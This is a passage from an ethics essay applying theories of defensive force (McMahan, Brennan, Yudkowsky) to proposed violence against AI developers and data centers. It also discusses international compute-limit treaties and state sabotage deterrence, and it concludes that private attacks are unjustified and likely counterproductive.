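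McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, takes a position between these. He holds that people are liable to defensive killing if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an act that was not objectively justified. In his main example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car, which is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver is blameless, but McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill him to save herself, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. McMahan thinks a man is not liable if a villain has secretly wired his phone to a bomb, because the man had no reason to think a call could kill anyone.

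AI executives are more like the driver, since many of them have publicly acknowledged the danger. On McMahan's account, neither good intentions nor leaving the dangerous work to others would protect them from liability. He argues that an official who invents specious legal arguments for torture can be liable for torture that someone else carries out.

Being replaceable does not fully excuse someone either. In another example from the encyclopedia, a villain holds a victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a liter of water, and 100 liters are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one if that is necessary to escape. A researcher who says that someone else would do the work is in a similar position. But killing a helper is pointless if it does not let the victim escape.

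Under McMahan's account, the attacker also takes a risk, because liability depends on the facts rather than on what the attacker believes. He describes a frightened resident who mistakes a stranded motorist for the motorist's twin, an escaped murderer, and lunges at him with a knife. The mistake is reasonable, but the motorist is still permitted to kill the resident in self-defense. If AI turned out to be safe, someone who had attacked a developer to prevent extinction would be in the resident's position.

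Liability is harder to judge for people other than executives. McMahan says a murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child, but he does not specify which causal connections are close enough, so the status of an investor or a junior engineer is unclear. The neighbors are plainly not liable. Someone who accepts that the danger is real could still reasonably conclude that some executives are liable, so the case against attacking them has to rest mainly on the other conditions.

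### Necessity and the prospect of success

Brennan takes "necessary" to mean that there is no good alternative, rather than no alternative at all. A bystander who sees a gunman shooting at children does not have to try reasoning with him first. A person planning an attack might say that lobbying for an AI treaty is as futile as reasoning with the gunman.

But an attack could also damage efforts at coordinated international action, which *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* describes as perhaps the only viable path to safety. Even a small setback to those efforts could outweigh the benefit of delaying AI development by weeks or a few months.

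McMahan points out that even a liable person should not be killed if killing them would be pointless. His example is a would-be murderer whose gun you know is unloaded. When Ann shoots the president, she prevents the launch he was about to order, but killing an AI executive would leave colleagues and competitors free to continue developing AI.

Many people think victims may fight back even when they have no hope of winning, which is a good reason not to make success a strict requirement for self-defense. But a victim who fights a hopeless battle usually risks only their own safety and the aggressor's. Someone who claims to defend eight billion other people risks their lives without their consent. An attack that makes extinction more likely overall does not defend them.

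### Harm to people who share the same computers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two tests of proportionality. *Narrow* proportionality limits the harm a defender may do to people who are liable to defensive harm, and *wide* proportionality limits the harm to everyone else. Killing a liable person would easily pass the narrow test if it saved humanity. The wide test is harder to pass, because the good achieved must be considerably greater than the harm to people who have done nothing to lose their protection.

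Sabotage is harder to justify than it looks. *The Limits of Self-Defense* argues that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than injure a bystander less severely. A saboteur who avoids hurting executives may do the opposite and shift harm from people who might be liable to people who certainly are not.

AI companies share some computing facilities with hospitals and other essential services, so an attack could easily affect people the attacker never thought about. In 2020, criminals demanding a ransom disabled computers at a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, apparently while targeting the university it belonged to. The hospital had to turn away ambulances. One patient died after being taken to another city, although prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her.

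If an outage disrupted the care of 10,000 patients and raised each one's risk of death by one in 1,000, ten more of them would die on average. Many philosophers think deaths caused as a side effect are easier to justify than intended killings, so ten such deaths might be proportionate if the outage saved humanity, but not if it only caused a week's delay and saved nobody.

### The most permissive view

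Brennan defends a *moral parity thesis*, which holds that people may do to government officials whatever they may do to private individuals who commit the same injustice. He thinks this can justify assassinating a leader to prevent an unjust war. *Reason* reports that he would also let people join the military to sabotage some of its operations.

Brennan does not think private citizens must always leave such matters to the state. Econlib's *When All Else Fails for Christmas* quotes his example of Batman, who has a good plan to free Gotham City from a villain when the government's plan is far worse. He says the government should defer to Batman. On this view, an attacker's lack of official authority is not in itself an objection to the attack.

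Even so, Brennan's argument gives little support to attacks on AI developers. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he defends force against immediate injustice and distinguishes it from violence meant to change laws or society. Shooting a police officer who is beating a motorist may save that motorist. Someone who attacks an AI company is usually trying to change the direction of an industry, and Brennan thinks violence is rarely a good way to fix a systematic problem. Nobody has a promising private plan to stop AI worldwide.

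Brennan also answers the worry that resistance will provoke a harsh response. He imagines a bully who says, "Give me your lunch money or I'll beat up two other kids," and argues that you still have the right to defend yourself. He adds that the United States did not respond to the killings of four presidents and 13 members of Congress with purges. That is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions of a crackdown. But the bully example gives less support to someone who attacks AI developers, because a person who claims to defend everybody is also responsible for protecting the two other kids.

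In *When All Else Fails*, a review of Brennan's book of the same name, Sepe objects that private judgment can cause chains of violence. For example, a bystander who thinks an officer is using force unjustly might attack the officer, and a second bystander who thinks the first is the wrongdoer might then attack the first. All of them may be sincere. Sepe argues that people who disagree about justice can often still agree on a fair procedure for making decisions. Such agreement is particularly important for AI, since some people expect it to kill everyone and others expect it to save millions of lives.

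### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky distinguishes law from private violence by whether people can foresee and avoid the force. In a well-functioning state, force comes from a few sources, such as the national government and the city, and people can learn their rules. They know, for example, that paying their taxes will keep the state from using force against them over taxes. Private violence can come from anyone, for reasons the victim may never have heard of.

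Yudkowsky doesn't claim that lawful force is always just. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest can predict the punishment for refusing and still be badly wronged, but he can at least avoid the punishment by complying. Altman had no public rule he could have obeyed to avoid the firebomb.

An organized group could try to meet this standard by announcing that it would attack any company that trained a model above a certain size. But another group could threaten any company that slowed down, and no company could obey both. A company would also have no court in which to argue that it had stayed within the limit.

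Yudkowsky also argues that only force applied everywhere could stop superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues, who work with him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to do this. The United States and China would lead it, and it would eventually have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

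| What the agreement would cover | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed without approval |
| Computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the agreement's strict limits would allow. The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level after five years with less than half a percent of the original computing. Inspectors would then have to watch far smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

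Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If they failed, countries could use other means to disrupt a forbidden project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures. Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea building an unmonitored data center with stolen chips. He would have the United States and China plainly warn North Korea to shut it down, and destroy the data center with conventional weapons if North Korea refused. He wants the threat to be explicit because wars have started when leaders failed to predict how other countries would respond.

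Yudkowsky denies that this proposal licenses private attacks. An airstrike on a rogue data center would preserve a ban that was already working everywhere else, whereas a private attacker who destroyed one data center today would leave all the others running. The operators of a rogue data center would also have known the rule and could have avoided the strike by obeying it.

*You can't trust violence* adds that it is hard to think of a more legitimate use of violence than a government using it to prevent everyone's death. That is a good reason for states to enforce a ban if the ban would work. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement does not yet have the political will behind it and that secret projects might defeat it.

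### When states are lawless or too slow

Critics of Yudkowsky's distinction point out that states can be as arbitrary as any private attacker, since officials can make exceptions to their own rules and punish people who thought they had obeyed. In Lennard and Cortright's *Is Political Violence Ever Acceptable?*, a debate about political violence in general, Natasha Lennard argues that accepting the state's own definition of violence is harmful. She would ask which violent practices continue every day without anyone having to justify them.

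AI's critics can fairly ask developers to justify the risks they impose. Yudkowsky can also accept that state force is sometimes lawless. His test for lawful force is whether people can predict and avoid it, and capricious state force fails that test. Private attacks add another unpredictable danger without making the state any more lawful. His argument does not settle what people may do to defend themselves against a lawless state, or whether such a state should have the power to enforce an AI treaty.

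Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse powers to track researchers and monitor computers. They propose shared controls and narrow limits on those powers, and argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could let one to ten people control superintelligence. That comparison will not reassure someone who expects neither government misuse nor such concentrated control.

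One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament was loyal to rules the king was breaking, rather than because of its official status. This is a good objection to drawing the line simply between states and everyone else. But Parliament was an established institution that could collect taxes, command an army and publish its demands. A lone attacker has none of these ways to make force accountable or predictable.

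Charles's trial in 1649 is also a less clear precedent than it seems, because soldiers had kept many members out of Parliament, and those who remained set up the court that condemned him. Yudkowsky's test doesn't settle exactly when a rebel body becomes lawful enough to use force, which is hard to say, but a person acting in secret clearly doesn't qualify.

Laws may also come too late. *AI doomers built a radical ideology*, an article critical of AI safety advocates, asks when patience with democratic institutions becomes "a moral abdication", and says that no prominent advocate has answered. Yudkowsky would reply that if only a worldwide ban can prevent extinction, people still have no better option than to seek one, even when they have run out of time.

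This reply is bleak, and it depends on the claim that private force would fail. If one person could prevent extinction by stopping another, as Ann does when she prevents a nuclear launch, many accounts of defensive force would permit it without official authority. Opponents of violence have good reasons to think AI development is not such a case, but they have not shown that it never could be.

### When states sabotage one another

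In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different role for state force. If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage by building superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The three men compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it fears the other's response.

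This threat would be more predictable than private violence, since it can deter the other side only if they know about it. But without an agreed limit, a government might not know which project would provoke an attack. Each side would judge the other's work from its own intelligence, which could be wrong. Even a successful strike might strengthen a rival's determination, as Israel's attack on Osirak seems to have done in Iraq.

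Private attacks would be especially dangerous under such a system. If a data center failed while two governments were threatening each other's AI projects, officials could mistake private sabotage for an attack by a foreign state and retaliate.

State authority does not by itself make an attack right. A government that bombed a data center would still have to show that the threat was real and that milder measures would not work, and to weigh the deaths of cleaners and neighbors. But a treaty can help it meet these conditions. Inspectors can supply better evidence than a lone attacker has, and sanctions give the operators a chance to comply before anyone uses force. If the treaty already controls other projects, stopping the remaining one is also more likely to prevent superintelligence. A state that sabotages a rival without a treaty has fewer of these advantages.

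Even a lawful strike could be disproportionate if it started a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks North Korea probably would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, because its leaders would know how badly that would end for them. He would accept the risk to preserve the ban. Someone who thinks superintelligence is less dangerous, or nuclear retaliation more likely, could reasonably refuse to take that risk.
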